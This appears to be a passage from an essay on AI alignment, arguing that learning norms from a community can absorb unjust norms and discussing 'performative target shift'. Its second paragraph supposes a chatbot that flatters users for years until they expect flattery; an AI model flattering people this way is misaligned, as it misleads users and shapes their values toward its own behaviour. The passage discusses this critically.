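It would not solve a more serious problem. Under this approach, the community decides which conduct counts by punishing the rest. If the members of a club fell silent whenever a woman spoke, a machine that learned their norms perfectly would learn that women should keep quiet. Someone outside the club would have to tell the machine that this norm was different from the one about ties, and would need a principle to explain why.

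The machine may also change the norms it is supposed to learn. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses the term *performative target shift* for the way an AI system's actions can influence the values by which people later judge it. It suggests, for example, that widespread contact with AI systems could gradually make people more willing to accept machines that act on their own. If a chatbot flattered its users for years and they came to expect flattery, they might start to treat plain criticism as rude. A new machine that studied their reactions would learn to flatter them, and it would be right about the norm, even though an earlier machine had helped create that norm.
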